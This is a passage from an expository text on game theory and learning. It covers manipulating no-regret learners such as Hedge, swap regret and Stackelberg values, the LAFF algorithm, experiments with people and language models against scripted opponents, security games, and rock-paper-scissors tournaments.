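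The winnings are also still measured against fixed strategies. Against the myopic best responder, no fixed action beats uniform play, so nothing moves Phased Aggression out of its first phase, and it ends up near zero although 1,000 points were available. It can instead use a learner with history-based experts. With Hedge running on the 27 one-move rules, R rises to 81 and each phase takes about 163 rounds, because the right rule wins every round. The player then wins roughly 100 points in 1,000 rounds, whereas unprotected Hedge with the same rules wins more than 900.

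The bound on losses holds against any opponent, including one who fakes a habit and later reverses it. But Müller and colleagues guarantee winnings of order T only against an oblivious opponent whose moves a fixed strategy could exploit. An opponent who reacts may return to equilibrium play after starting to lose.

Suppose the half-rock opponent does this after losing ten points in a match of 100,000 rounds. Phased Aggression takes about 11,000 rounds to win those ten points and can win nothing more after that, so it finishes with about 10 points instead of 17,100. Its regret guarantee still holds, because the best fixed action also stops gaining when the opponent changes. Against the moves the opponent actually made, that action would have earned about 2,750 points by then, well within the regret that the theorem allows. A player who always played paper would not have collected those points,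 because the opponent would have lost its ten points and changed strategy after about 40 rounds. Müller and colleagues leave open how far similar guarantees are possible against adaptive opponents in zero-sum games.

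## When the opponent is itself a learner

An adaptive opponent may be using a no-regret rule of its own, which can make it predictable. Hedge's next mixture, for example, depends only on its learning rate and on what each action would have earned so far, so anyone who knows the rule and the payoffs can calculate that mixture exactly. Researchers call the player who follows the rule the learner and the player who plans around it the optimiser, and the reader could be either.

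### The cap in zero-sum games

In a zero-sum game, the optimiser's gain can't exceed the learner's regret, as Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, prove. Let V be the value of the game to the optimiser and R the learner's regret after T rounds. The proof takes two lines:

1. No mixture secures more than V, so some fixed action of the learner would have held the optimiser's average play to V per round or less.
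2. The learner did at most R worse than that action, so the optimiser's total is at most T × V + R.

Over 1,000 rounds of rock-paper-scissors, Hedge's regret is at most 47 points. Because Hedge starts from uniform play, its expected loss is at most 23 points. An optimiser who best-responds to Hedge's current mixture every round ends up repeating rock, scissors, paper and wins about 16 points. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis prove that this simple policy always comes within R of the best possible sequence of moves, so planning further ahead can add little.

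Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026), in *No Coin Left Behind*, trace the surplus to two sources. The passive source is the time the learner takes to give up bad actions. Take the version of rock-paper-scissors with a fourth move that loses to the other three, and let the optimiser play the three good moves uniformly. Hedge starts with a quarter of its probability on the fourth move and loses points until it has abandoned it. Over 1,000 rounds this costs about 5.6 points, nearly all of them in the first 100 rounds. Assos, Dagan and Daskalakis (2024), in *Maximizing utility in multi-agent environments by anticipating the behavior of other learners*, give a formula for long matches:

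passive surplus ≥ ln(m/k) / η

Here m is the number of actions the learner has, k is the number that are best responses to the optimiser's equilibrium strategy, and η is the learning rate. A slower learner gives up surplus for longer. In ordinary rock-paper-scissors, every action is a best response to uniform play, so m equals k and the passive surplus is zero.

The active surplus comes from the learner's delay in reacting. Suppose the optimiser alternates between two mixtures, one with two thirds rock and one third paper, the other with two thirds scissors and one third paper, so that its average play is uniform. After the first mixture, Hedge leans towards paper just as the optimiser turns to scissors. This wins the optimiser about 5 points in 1,000 rounds. The player who repeats rock, paper, scissors wins about 15, because rotating through pure moves makes Hedge lean further each time.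 The active surplus grows in proportion to ηT.

These two sources match the two terms of Hedge's regret bound, so the usual learning rate, of order 1/√T, balances them and leaves a surplus of order √T. For learners with noisy feedback, *Noise Shapes the Surplus* (2026) gives conditions under which an optimiser with a fixed strategy earns at most a constant surplus, while alternating play can still earn an amount that grows with the sum of the learning rates.

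None of this matters much in a short match, because sixteen points is less than the standard deviation that luck alone produces over 1,000 rounds.

### Games where interests only partly conflict

Outside zero-sum games, the natural benchmark for the optimiser is the Stackelberg value, the most it could earn per round by announcing a mixed strategy and sticking to it while the other player best-responds, breaking ties in the optimiser's favour. In zero-sum games, this equals the ordinary value of the game.

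Deng and colleagues prove that an optimiser can earn nearly the Stackelberg value per round against any no-regret learner, as long as none of the learner's actions is redundant. An action is redundant if some mixture of the learner's other actions does at least as well against everything the optimiser can play. The optimiser plays the Stackelberg mixture, adjusted slightly so that the reply it wants is the learner's only best reply. Any other reply then adds to the learner's regret, so a no-regret learner can choose one in only a vanishing share of rounds.

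The guarantee holds only when there is a single learner. In *Playing Against No-Regret Players*, D'Andrea (2022) gives an example in which two learners want to coordinate with each other and the optimiser has only one action. The optimiser earns 1 if the learners settle on one option and 0 if they settle on the other. The Stackelberg value is 1, but both learners can settle at the start on the option that earns the optimiser 0 and never have a reason to switch.

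An optimiser facing one learner can sometimes do far better than the Stackelberg value. Deng and colleagues' example is a game with the following payoffs, the optimiser's first and the learner's second:

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

In their version, the 0.1 is a number that shrinks towards zero as the match gets longer. The Stackelberg value is 0. If the optimiser commits to Bottom more than half the time, the learner's best response is Middle, and the optimiser loses 2. If it commits to Bottom half the time or less, no column gives the optimiser a positive average.

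Now suppose the optimiser plays Top for 500 rounds and then Bottom for 500. The next table shows what each of the learner's actions would have earned in total.

| After round | Left | Middle | Right | Leading action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 50 | −500 | 0 | Left |
| 550 | 0 | −450 | 0 | Left and Right |
| 750 | −200 | −250 | 0 | Right |
| 1,000 | −450 | 0 | 0 | Middle and Right |

A learner that always chose the leading action would play Left for about the first 550 rounds, in which the optimiser scores 0, and then Right for 450 rounds, in which the optimiser scores 2 per round. The optimiser earns about 900 points, or 0.9 per round. If the shrinking number replaces 0.1, the optimiser's average approaches 1 per round in long matches.

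Hedge takes longer to settle on Left, so at its usual learning rate it concedes less, about 570 points in 1,000 rounds. Yet it played almost perfectly by the standard it was designed to meet, which is low regret. It earned roughly −9 points and the best fixed action would have earned 0, so its regret is only about 9 points.

### Why totals mislead and swap regret helps

The scheme works on every mean-based learner, a definition Deng and colleagues take from work on auctions by Mark Braverman and colleagues. A learner is mean-based if it plays an action with probability at most γ whenever that action's total payoff is more than γT behind another's, where γ tends to zero as the match gets longer. Hedge and most other popular no-regret rules are mean-based.

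Such a learner gives the first round the same weight as the latest one. Middle is the best reply in every round of the second half of the match, but it starts that half 500 points behind and catches up only at the end of the match.

The mistake shows up in swap regret, which measures how much the learner would have gained by replacing every use of one action with another, separately for each action. Hedge plays Right about 124 times while the optimiser is on Top and about 433 times while it is on Bottom. Playing Middle instead each time would have lost about 124 points and gained about 433, a net gain of about 309. Ordinary regret doesn't reveal this because its only comparison with Middle is playing it in all 1,000 rounds, including those in which Left was the best choice.

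This scheme fails against a learner whose swap regret per round tends to zero, and so does any other. If we group the rounds by the learner's action, low swap regret means that the action in each sizeable group is close to a best response to the optimiser's average mixture in that group. The optimiser therefore does no better in the group than if it had announced that mixture in advance, which would earn it at most the Stackelberg value per round. Deng and colleagues conclude that the optimiser's total over T rounds can exceed T times the Stackelberg value only by an amount that grows more slowly than T.

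Learners with only two actions get this protection automatically. There are three ways to replace their actions: always play the first, always play the second, or exchange the two. The gain from exchanging them is the sum of the gains from the other two replacements, so low ordinary regret implies low swap regret. This is why the example needs three columns.

With more actions, a learner needs low swap regret to hold an optimiser to roughly the Stackelberg value. Mansour, Mohri and colleagues (2022), in *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games*, prove that if a rule can incur swap regret R on some sequence of payoffs, there is a game in which an optimiser earns R/2 more than T times the Stackelberg value over T rounds. Avrim Blum and Yishay Mansour's construction keeps swap regret to the order of √(TN ln N) for N actions, a moderately weaker guarantee than Hedge's bound on ordinary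 regret, which is smaller by a factor of about √N.

Protection is harder for a learner with private information, such as a bidder who values each item differently. Mansour and colleagues show that in some of these games, an optimiser can beat the Stackelberg benchmark by an amount proportional to T even if the learner runs a separate no-swap-regret rule for each possible valuation. They define a stricter measure that gives full protection, but the running time of their method grows exponentially with the number of valuations.

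### How hard the best manipulation is to compute

Top-then-Bottom is easy to find in a table with six cells. Deng and colleagues describe the general problem as steering. The learner's totals define a position, each action by the optimiser moves it in a known direction, and the region it is in determines what the learner plays. Deng and colleagues left open how to find the most profitable sequence of actions.

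Unless P = NP, no efficient method can find an optimiser's best play against these learners in every game. Assos, Dagan and Daskalakis proved this first for fictitious play. Their proof shows only that it is hard to tell whether the optimiser can earn a total of T over T rounds or at most T − 1, so a fast method might still have come within one point of the optimum. Assos, Dagan and Rajaraman (2025), in *Computational Intractability of Strategizing against Online Learners*, ruled this out for Hedge. They built games that encode a travelling-salesman problem in which every distance is 1 or 2. An efficient method that always came close enough to the best total would find nearly shortest tours, which is NP-hard, so any efficient method must sometimes fall short by an amount proportional to T.

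In 2026, Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis extended this to essentially all mean-based learners. Their result holds for each deterministic rule whose threshold γ shrinks fast enough, even if the optimiser tailors its method to that rule. It also holds if the optimiser may mix actions in every round but is compared only with the best sequence of pure actions.

Their games encode a network of linked points. To gain from a point, the optimiser first spends rounds making one of the learner's actions attractive. It then collects a payoff each time the learner uses that action, but each use makes the action less attractive. If the optimiser does this for two linked points, the learner switches to an "alarm" action and the payoffs stop. The optimiser's total gain therefore depends on how many points it can choose with no links between them. Even approximating the largest such set is NP-hard.

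In zero-sum games, by contrast, best-responding to a no-regret learner's current mixture is nearly optimal and easy to compute. This depends on the learner having low regret. Ahmadi and colleagues' hardness result for zero-sum games concerns follow-the-leader, which does not guarantee low regret.

These theorems do not protect a learner from manipulation in general. They concern the worst case, in specially constructed games whose number of actions grows with the length of the match, and they rule out only near-optimal manipulation. An optimiser can still compute its Stackelberg mixture efficiently with linear programming, and switching once from Top to Bottom takes almost no computation. Researchers have also found efficient strategies for particular settings, including some auctions and contracts, and for playing against Hedge when each side has two actions. A learner who worries about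 manipulation should use a no-swap-regret rule, which works however much computing power the opponent has.

### Choosing a rule for an opponent who plans ahead

The learner must choose a rule before knowing the opponent's payoffs. In *Pareto-Optimal Algorithms for Learning in Games*, Arunachaleswaran, Collina and Schneider (2024) assume that the learner knows its own payoffs and commits to a rule, and that the opponent sees the rule and plays whatever sequence of actions is best for itself. One rule dominates another if it earns the learner at least as much per round in the long run for all possible opponent payoffs, and strictly more for some. A rule is Pareto-optimal if no other rule dominates it.

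Hedge and the wider family of similar rules fail this test in some games. Every no-swap-regret rule passes, as do infinitely many other rules, and the rule that dominates Hedge in a particular game is often one of these others.

The proofs represent each rule by its "menu", the set of long-run outcomes that an opponent can bring about by playing against it. An outcome records how often each pair of actions occurs. In the Top-then-Bottom game, Hedge's menu includes an outcome close to half Top with Left and half Bottom with Right. A no-swap-regret rule's menu doesn't include this outcome, because the opponent plays Bottom whenever the rule plays Right, and Middle is a better reply to Bottom. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues prove that all no-swap-regret rules have the same menu, and that every no-regret rule's menu contains it. An opponent therefore has no reason to care which no-swap-regret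 rule it faces, although the rules may look very different.

A longer menu is sometimes better for the learner. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues cite work on contracts in which both sides do better when the learner uses a rule that the other side can manipulate. A learner who removes every opportunity for manipulation may also remove a menu item that would benefit both players.

A learner with some idea of the opponent's motives can choose the extra items deliberately. *Learning to Play Against Unknown Opponents* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and Schneider, 2025) assumes that the learner has a list of possible payoff functions for the opponent, with a probability for each, and gives an efficient method for finding the best no-regret rule. Under this rule, the learner in effect offers each type of opponent a pattern of play, and falls back on no-swap-regret play if the opponent departs from it.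 The learner can therefore use its beliefs about the opponent and keep its worst-case protection.

The learner might earn more without the no-regret requirement, but the known method takes time that grows exponentially when both the game and the list of types are large, and a key step in it is NP-hard. The two exceptions are small problems and a learner that only maximises its payoff against the worst type on the list.

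Unlike the models used against human habits, this one describes what the opponent wants rather than what it tends to do. It also assumes that the opponent pursues those aims perfectly over the whole match. That is a strong assumption when the opponent faces Hedge, because finding the best way to manipulate Hedge may be intractable. It is more plausible when the opponent faces a rule that leaves it a short list of patterns to choose from.

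### When both players could gain

In a zero-sum game, the only reason not to exploit an opponent is the risk. In other games, exploitation can also destroy an agreement that would have paid more. DiGiovanni and Tewari study this problem in *Balancing Adaptability and Non-exploitability in Repeated Games* (2021), and illustrate it with a version of the game called Chicken:

| | Column yields | Column insists |
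|---|---|---|
| Row yields | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.25, 1 |
| Row insists | 1, 0.25 | 0, 0 |

If Column always insists, Row's best response is to yield and accept 0.25. A player who reliably learns best responses therefore gives others a reason to bully it. But two players who both always insist earn nothing, while players who take turns insisting average 0.625 each. Adapting well to the opponent isn't enough, because the opponent may have chosen its behaviour with that adaptation in mind.

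DiGiovanni and Tewari's algorithm, Lead and Follow Fairly (LAFF), aims for low regret against three kinds of opponent while making bullying unprofitable. The benchmark differs for each kind:

| Opponent | Behaviour | Benchmark for LAFF |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded memory | Follows a fixed rule based on the last K rounds | Best long-run average available against that rule |
| Follower | Learns to best-respond once LAFF's play settles down | Best enforceable deal for LAFF, or the egalitarian deal if the follower insists on fairness |
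| Adversarial | Anything | The payoff LAFF can guarantee by itself |

The egalitarian deal maximises the smaller of the two players' gains over what each could guarantee alone. In Chicken, each player can guarantee 0.25, and the egalitarian deal is to take turns. A deal is enforceable if K rounds of punishment would take more from the opponent than it could gain by breaking the deal.

LAFF works through six stages, starting with the most ambitious:

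1. Learn a best response, hoping to earn at least as much as the best enforceable deal would pay.
2. Demand that deal.
3. Learn a best response again, now aiming for the egalitarian payoff.
4. Demand the egalitarian deal.
5. Learn a best response again, aiming only for the guaranteed payoff.
6. Play the strategy that secures the guaranteed payoff.

It moves to the next stage only when its average payoff falls short of the current target by more than a margin for error, which shrinks as evidence builds up. The learning stages recur because the best payoff available against a fixed rule may be above, between or below the payoffs from the two deals.

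To guard against bullies, LAFF stops adapting if it earns less than a chosen fairness threshold while learning a best response. It then plays its part of the egalitarian deal, punishing deviations where that is needed to sustain the deal. It does the same in the last stage if the opponent is earning more than its egalitarian share.

In Chicken, the egalitarian deal needs no separate punishment. Against a Column who always insists, LAFF yields in half the rounds and insists in the other half. This lowers Column's average from 1 to 0.5, less than the 0.625 it would earn by taking turns, but it also lowers LAFF's own average from 0.25 to 0.125. That sacrifice makes sense only if it influences how the opponent plays or which program the opponent chooses to enter.

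DiGiovanni and Tewari prove that, with high probability, LAFF's regret grows roughly like T^(2/3) against all three kinds of opponent. A bully with bounded memory falls short of any payoff above its egalitarian share by an amount proportional to T.

The theorem rests on a long list of assumptions:

- Both players know all the payoffs and can see a shared random signal, which lets them coordinate on taking turns.
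- An enforceable egalitarian deal exists.
- Followers either accept any enforceable deal or insist on exactly the egalitarian share.
- An adversarial opponent must not earn more than its egalitarian share while LAFF plays safely, since LAFF would treat it as a bully.
- A bounded-memory opponent gives every action some probability in every situation.

The last condition excludes opponents who never forgive. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, an opponent might cooperate unconditionally, in which case LAFF should defect, or it might cooperate only until someone defects and then defect for ever. The two look identical until LAFF defects, and by then it may have lost the chance of mutual cooperation. No algorithm can guarantee a best response to both. Testing for weaknesses doesn't carry this risk against an opponent who is merely biased.

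The match also has to be long, because with two actions per player and three rounds of memory, the algorithm's learning stages distinguish 16,384 situations, counting the random signals. In experiments with 11 games and 200,000 rounds per match, LAFF's regret levelled off in most games, but in three it kept growing in proportion to the number of rounds against some opponents it should have handled.

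DiGiovanni and Tewari also played eight algorithms against one another. The next table shows the average payoffs for three of them, with the row player's payoff listed first. Bully always plays for the best deal for itself, whatever its opponent does. Q-learning is a standard method for learning a best response.

| | Against Bully | Against Q-learning | Against LAFF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bully | 0.48, 0.44 | 0.91, 0.63 | 0.61, 0.49 |
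| Q-learning | 0.68, 0.85 | 0.83, 0.74 | 0.71, 0.84 |
| LAFF | 0.55, 0.61 | 0.90, 0.66 | 0.77, 0.74 |

Bullying does very well against an opponent who gives in and badly against another bully. None of the eight algorithms scored higher against LAFF than LAFF itself did, so two people who have both chosen LAFF have no reason to switch. But Bully paired with Q-learning is stable in the same sense, and two people who both choose Bully get the worst result in the table.

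LAFF is hard to exploit, but it also exploits opponents that accept an unequal deal. It earns 0.90 against Q-learning, almost as much as Bully does, because it tries for the best deal for itself before trying an equal one. It cooperates with opponents that would refuse anything less than an equal deal. DiGiovanni and Tewari acknowledge that LAFF can also be too harsh, since it punishes any opponent that leaves it with less than its fair share, even one that gains nothing by doing so.

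## Experiments on whether biases can be turned into gains

The theorems about manipulating learners assume an optimiser who knows the learner's rule and plans the whole match without error. People in experiments know much less, but they have still manipulated some learning rules. Programs that try to exploit people's habits have had more mixed results.

### Teaching a program to give way

Dürsch, Kolb and colleagues (2008), in *Rage Against the Machines*, had 681 people each run a firm for 40 rounds against a rival firm run by a program. In every round, both firms chose how much to produce, and each extra unit from either firm lowered the price by 1. As long as the price stayed above zero, a firm earned

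profit = (108 − own output − rival's output) × own output

The game isn't zero-sum. In equilibrium, both firms produce 36 and earn 1,296. A firm that commits to producing 54 earns 1,458, the Stackelberg value, because the rival's best response is to cut its output to 27, which earns the rival 729.

People knew that the program followed a fixed rule, but not which rule. The table gives average outputs in the main internet version of the experiment.

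| Program | How it chose its output | People's average output | Program's average output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic best responder | Best response to the person's last output | 52 | 28 |
| Fictitious play | Best response to all the person's past outputs | 46 | 32 |
| Trial and error | Kept moving by 4 in the same direction while profits rose, and otherwise turned back | 49 | 32 |
| Reinforcement learning | Favoured outputs close to those that had earned the most | 47 | 36 |
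| Imitation | Copied the person's last output if the person had earned more | 46 | 48 |

People earned more than every program except imitation, usually by producing a lot until the program cut its output. Economists call this strategic teaching, which means giving up profit now to change what a learner does later. Suppose both firms are producing the equilibrium quantity of 36 and the person switches to 54. The person earns only 972 in the first round, which is 324 less than the equilibrium profit. A myopic best responder then cuts its output to 27, and the person earns 162 more than the equilibrium profit in every later round, so two of those rounds make up the loss. Fictitious play takes longer to teach because it gives old rounds as much weight as new ones.

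Against the myopic best responder, 19% of first-time players produced at least 50 in nearly every round, and 32% of returning players did so. One person found something better, a cycle of four outputs. Without the small random errors that Dürsch and colleagues added to the program, it works like this:

| Person's output | Program's output | Person's profit |
|---|---|---|
| 108 | 33 | −108 |
| 70 | 0 | 2,660 |
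| 54 | 19 | 1,890 |
| 42 | 27 | 1,638 |

When the person floods the market, the program leaves for a round, and the person then profits while the program returns. The person averages 1,520 per round over this cycle, which is more than the Stackelberg value and only 2 less than the best possible cycle.

Earning more than the program is easier than earning more than the equilibrium payoff of 1,296. First-time players averaged slightly less than that against the myopic best responder, fictitious play and trial and error. Returning players averaged more against the first two, but they were internet participants who chose to return, so they may have been more skilled or more interested than the others. Nine of the ten highest scores came against reinforcement learning, where luck mattered most. The top scorer averaged 2,117 because the program happened to settle on an output of about 10.

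A comparison with a simulated player gives better evidence of teaching. The simulated player knew the program's next output, including any random error, and best-responded to it without considering later rounds. Returning players still earned more than the simulated player against the myopic best responder, trial-and-error and reinforcement learning programs. They could only have done this by influencing what the programs did in later rounds.

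### Why imitation held out

Against imitation, people earned less than half of what they earned against the myopic best responder, fictitious play or trial and error. Suppose again that both firms produce 36 and the person switches to 54. The person earns 972 and the program 648, so the program copies the person's output of 54, and both firms then earn nothing. If the person retreats to 27, the program earns 1,458 to the person's 729 and keeps producing 54. The person's attempt to teach the program has therefore given it the high-output position that the person wanted.

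In *Unbeatable Imitation*, three of the same researchers, Duersch, Oechssler and Schipper (2010), worked out how general this is. They consider symmetric games and an opponent who knows the imitator's rule and first move, never makes a mistake and plans for an infinitely long match. They measure the opponent's success by its lead, meaning its total payoff minus the imitator's. In a game with finitely many actions, the lead can grow without limit only if there is a group of actions in which each action loses to another member of the group. In games with two actions, the lead never exceeds the largest lead possible in a single round.

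Rock-paper-scissors is such a group, so an imitator can lose every round. Imitation is therefore one of the worst rules for this game, which researchers have used most often to study exploitation.

A rule that is hard to beat can also earn little. In the market experiment, both the imitating program and its opponents ended up with low profits, because copying the larger producer pushes output up until little profit is left. A player who cares about its own payoff may prefer a rule that an opponent can manipulate. But *Strategic Teaching and Learning in Games* (Schipper, 2022) shows that no rule can learn equilibrium play in all finite games without using the opponent's payoffs and also be one that a player has an incentive to adopt, because a player can do better by teaching a learning opponent.

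### How large a bias people notice

To exploit a fixed bias, a player has to detect it but does not have to teach the opponent anything. In *Do We Detect and Exploit Mixed Strategy Play by Opponents?* (Shachat and Swarthout, 2003), 102 students played 200 rounds of a zero-sum game against a program that chose Left with a fixed probability. The row player won 1 if both sides chose Left, 2 if both chose Right, and nothing otherwise. In equilibrium, both sides choose Left two thirds of the time and the row player earns 0.67 per round. The program chose Left between 19% and 91% of the time, depending on the student.

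In the second hundred rounds, 69 of the 102 students had clearly shifted towards the best response. Their payoffs rose reliably above the equilibrium level only when the program was more than about 15 percentage points from equilibrium. Some students in the column role failed even against programs that chose Left about 30% of the time, while others in the same role earned nearly the maximum.

A threshold of this size is reasonable. If the program chooses Left 75% of the time, the row player can gain only 0.08 per round, and confirming the bias at two standard errors takes about 130 rounds. If it chooses Left 51% of the time, the gain is 0.31 per round, and about 36 rounds are enough to confirm the bias.

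In *Cognitive load and mixed strategies*, Duffy, Naddeo and colleagues (2018) had 130 students play a similar game against a computer program. A student won 1 or 2 points, depending on the move, for choosing a different move from the program, and nothing for choosing the same one. Equilibrium play guaranteed an average of 0.667 points per round. Each student played 50 rounds against a program with an obvious weakness and 50 against one designed to exploit students.

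| Program | Students' average payoff | Best response would earn |
|---|---|---|
| Chose each move half the time at random | 0.787 | 1.00 |
| Repeated up, down, down | 0.790 | 1.33 |
| Bet on the student's recent move frequencies | 0.638 | – |
| Bet for or against win-stay lose-shift | 0.719 | – |

The students collected a little over a third of the available gain from the random program and less than a fifth from the repeating one, although its moves were completely predictable.

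Looking for patterns can also reduce earnings. The students had to remember a six-digit number while playing half of their rounds, and a single digit in the other half. They earned about 0.03 more per round with the harder memory task, after allowing for the program they faced. With the easier task, they improved over the 50 rounds but started from a lower level. Duffy and colleagues suggest that the students experimented too much early on and didn't have time to make up the lost earnings.

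Some patterns are also harder to detect than others. In *Repeated rock, paper, scissors play reveals limits in adaptive sequential behavior* (Brockbank and Vul, 2024), 411 people each played 300 rounds against one of 15 programs. Some programs followed a fixed pattern 90% of the time. People learned to beat those whose next move depended on a previous move, such as one that usually played whatever beat the person's last move. They did little better than chance when the program's next move depended on whether it had won, lost or tied. Win-stay lose-shift also depends on the previous result, so people may find it hard to exploit in one another even though it is common.

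### Programs that bet on people's habits

Duffy and colleagues designed two programs to exploit students' habits. Both played the equilibrium strategy in the first five rounds and in about half of the later ones, and tried to exploit a habit in the rest. One predicted that the student would keep choosing each move as often as in the last four rounds. Students playing against it earned 0.028 points per round less than the equilibrium payoff, or about 1.4 points over 50 rounds, a difference that was only just statistically significant.

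The other program counted how many of the student's last three choices fitted win-stay lose-shift. If at least two did, it bet that the student would follow the rule again, and otherwise it bet on the opposite. This program lost money, as students earned 0.052 per round more than the equilibrium payoff. Three choices are far too few to identify a habit, and the program had no way to detect that a student had none. Even against someone choosing at random, it would have made a bet in about half of the rounds.

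A longer record of an opponent's moves can help a player predict the next one more accurately. The other programs in Brockbank and Vul's experiment tracked sequences in the person's own moves and played to beat the move they predicted next. People won less often against the two most difficult of these programs than they would have by choosing at random.

People change how they play, however, when a program exploits their habits. In Spiliopoulos (2008), *Humans versus computer algorithms in repeated mixed strategy games*, people played 100 rounds against each of three programs designed to exploit common patterns in human play. The published version, *Strategic adaptation of humans playing computer algorithms in a repeated constant-sum game*, reports that participants changed both how often they used each action and how their choices depended on recent rounds. A model fitted to someone's play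 against one opponent may therefore mispredict how that person plays against another.

Ordinary learning rules are safer but may be too slow to profit from an opponent's biases. Dürsch and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Shachat and Swarthout in which such rules adjusted to people's departures from equilibrium, but not enough to raise their payoffs significantly.

### Guarding targets against human attackers

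Research on security games gives the clearest comparison between planning with and without a model of how people behave. A defender spreads a limited number of guards over several targets, and an attacker sees how often each target is guarded before choosing which to attack. The standard plan assumes that the attacker always best-responds. It often leaves several targets equally attractive to the attacker and assumes that he will choose the one that hurts the defender least. If attacking target A or target B is worth 2 to the attacker, but the defender loses 1 from an attack on A and 6 from an attack on B, the plan assumes a loss of 1. An attacker who chooses between them at random causes an average loss of 3.5.

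Yang, Kiekintveld and colleagues (2011), in *Improving Resource Allocation Strategy against Human Adversaries in Security Games*, planned the defender's strategy using a quantal response model, which allows for attackers' mistakes. This strategy did better against people playing the attackers than the leading earlier method did.

Pita, John and colleagues (2012) then tested MATCH, a method that doesn't use a fitted model, in *A Robust Approach to Addressing Human Adversaries in Security Games*. For each point an attacker gives up by choosing an inferior target, MATCH lets the defender lose at most a set number of points more than planned. In the example, an attacker gives up nothing by choosing B, so MATCH would have to move guards towards B. MATCH beat the quantal response defender even when that defender had a large amount of data to fit its model.

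Nguyen, Yang and colleagues (2013) reversed the result in *Analyzing the Effectiveness of Adversary Modeling in Security Games* by changing what the model assumed about attackers. It kept the quantal response formula but replaced each target's expected payoff with a weighted sum:

attractiveness = w₁ × chance of meeting a guard + w₂ × reward for success + w₃ × penalty for failure

The weights come from people's past choices, so the model can represent attackers who care more about the chance of getting caught than an expected-payoff calculation would imply. In experiments with 547 people and 11,102 games, the new defender clearly beat MATCH. Its advantage over MATCH was smaller against security experts, who played more rationally than the online workers.

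More data did not fix the first model, because the problem was its assumption about how people judge targets. A defender who can't test that assumption has good reason to prefer the robust plan.

### Language models against scripted opponents

Early language models were poor at exploiting even the simplest opponents. *Position* (2024), a paper criticising tests of whether language models understand other agents, describes open-source models that chose rock, paper and scissors about equally often against an opponent who played rock 100 times in a row. The models could predict that the opponent would play rock again, but they didn't use the prediction to choose their own move.

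By 2026, the best language models tested were exploiting opponents better than people did. In *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs*, Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues (2026) had four models play against the same 15 programs that Brockbank and Vul's participants had faced. Each model played 20 matches of 300 rounds against every program, with instructions based on those given to people.

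| | Simpler fixed patterns | Two of the three hardest fixed patterns | Hardest fixed pattern | Two hardest adaptive programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | Well above chance | Near chance | Near chance | Below equilibrium play |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT 5.1 | Higher than people | Higher than people | Near chance | Slightly above equilibrium play |
| GPT OSS 120B | Above chance | Near chance | Near chance | Below equilibrium play |

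The three stronger models gained most of their advantage over people by finding patterns sooner, and people who played long enough reached a similar win rate. GPT OSS 120B, a smaller open-weight model, got worse as its matches went on. Wang and colleagues suspect that it couldn't use a long history well. Newer models have since replaced all four.

Wang and colleagues also searched automatically for short programs that predicted each player's choices. The best simple program for people tracked how often the opponent had used each move overall. The programs for the two Gemini models tracked how often each move followed each previous move, and the one for GPT 5.1 used a still larger table. This fits the difference in results, but a program that predicts a player's choices well may not work the way the player does. The programs also didn't account for the opponent modelling the player in return,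 which may be why even the strong models gained so little from the adaptive opponents.

Language models can also be easy to exploit. *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (2025) compares models before and after they are trained to follow instructions. In ten-round matches of rock-paper-scissors, models with this training sometimes favoured one move far more strongly than the earlier versions ever did, especially after a win or a tie. The models also played an opponent that could read their probabilities before choosing. If a model gives rock a probability of 90% and splits the rest evenly, that opponent earns 0.85 per round on average by playing paper. A real opponent would have to infer the probabilities from past moves, so this test measures the most that anyone could win.

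The names of the moves can also affect the results, since a preference for a label can look like a strategy. *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (2026) relabelled the options because earlier work had found that models chose "1" more often than "2" or "3".

### What the laboratory leaves out

The stakes in these experiments were small. Dürsch and colleagues paid their laboratory participants about €10 for half an hour, and most of their internet participants played only for a place on a public list of high scores. People paid by results produced less, averaging 42 units, compared with 48 for people who received a fixed €10 and 49 for those on the internet. The unpaid matches may therefore exaggerate how aggressively people would try to teach a rival when their money depended on it. None of the experiments shows what people would do if a failed attempt could ruin them.

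The matches were also short, usually between 40 and 300 rounds. That is enough to exploit a program that is 20 percentage points from equilibrium, but not to find most of people's small biases. Someone who plays the same rival for years could find smaller biases, but the rival would have just as long to study that player.

Most importantly, the scripted opponents couldn't change their play in response to losses. A program that chose Left 19% of the time did so for all 200 rounds, however much it lost. People are more likely to adjust when they are losing, and players seem to expect this. In a similar market experiment with two human players, average output was 9% below the equilibrium level. Against the programs, it was 33% above that level, and 17% above when Dürsch and colleagues paid people by results.

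The attackers in the security games also had little reason to hide their habits, since nobody had told them that the defender's plan came from a model of people like them. An attacker who knew this could choose unusual targets while the defender was collecting data and then attack the targets left poorly guarded.

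## What tournaments show

Every entrant in a programming tournament has a reason to hide their program's habits and exploit those of the other programs. Few of the laboratory experiments had opponents like that. Darse Billings, a games researcher at the University of Alberta, ran two rock-paper-scissors tournaments for programs, in 1999 and 2000, with matches of 1,000 rounds. Programs could use the full record of the current match, but their opponents were anonymous, so they had to learn about each one from scratch. Billings told entrants in advance that the field would include deliberately weak programs. One played rock every time. Another, according to Bozsolik's *Opponent Modelling in RoShamBo*, played its own least-used move 80% of the time, much as people do when they try to look random.

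### Optimal and maximal play

Billings did not accept programs that only played at random, and warned that such an entry was "guaranteed to finish in the middle of the pack". In the newsgroup discussion before the first contest, Billings called random play "optimal", because nobody can beat it on average, and contrasted it with "maximal" play, which exploits an opponent's weaknesses. Maximal play is always risky, since a better predictor can exploit the player in turn. But a program that draws every match can't win a tournament in which others collect hundreds of points from weak entries.

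Random play guarantees the average score in expectation, but that may not be enough for a middle rank. The scores in a zero-sum tournament add up to zero, and a random player's expected score is zero whoever else enters. If eight of the other nine programs tie with one another and beat the last one heavily, the random entry finishes ninth out of ten. Bozsolik reports that the random entry in the 1999 contest did finish in the middle.

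Random play can also be beaten if an opponent can predict its random numbers. Before the contest, Tim Dierks submitted a program called Nostradamus that worked out the state of the tournament's random number generator and won every round against the random player. Billings congratulated Dierks but kept the program out of the official event.

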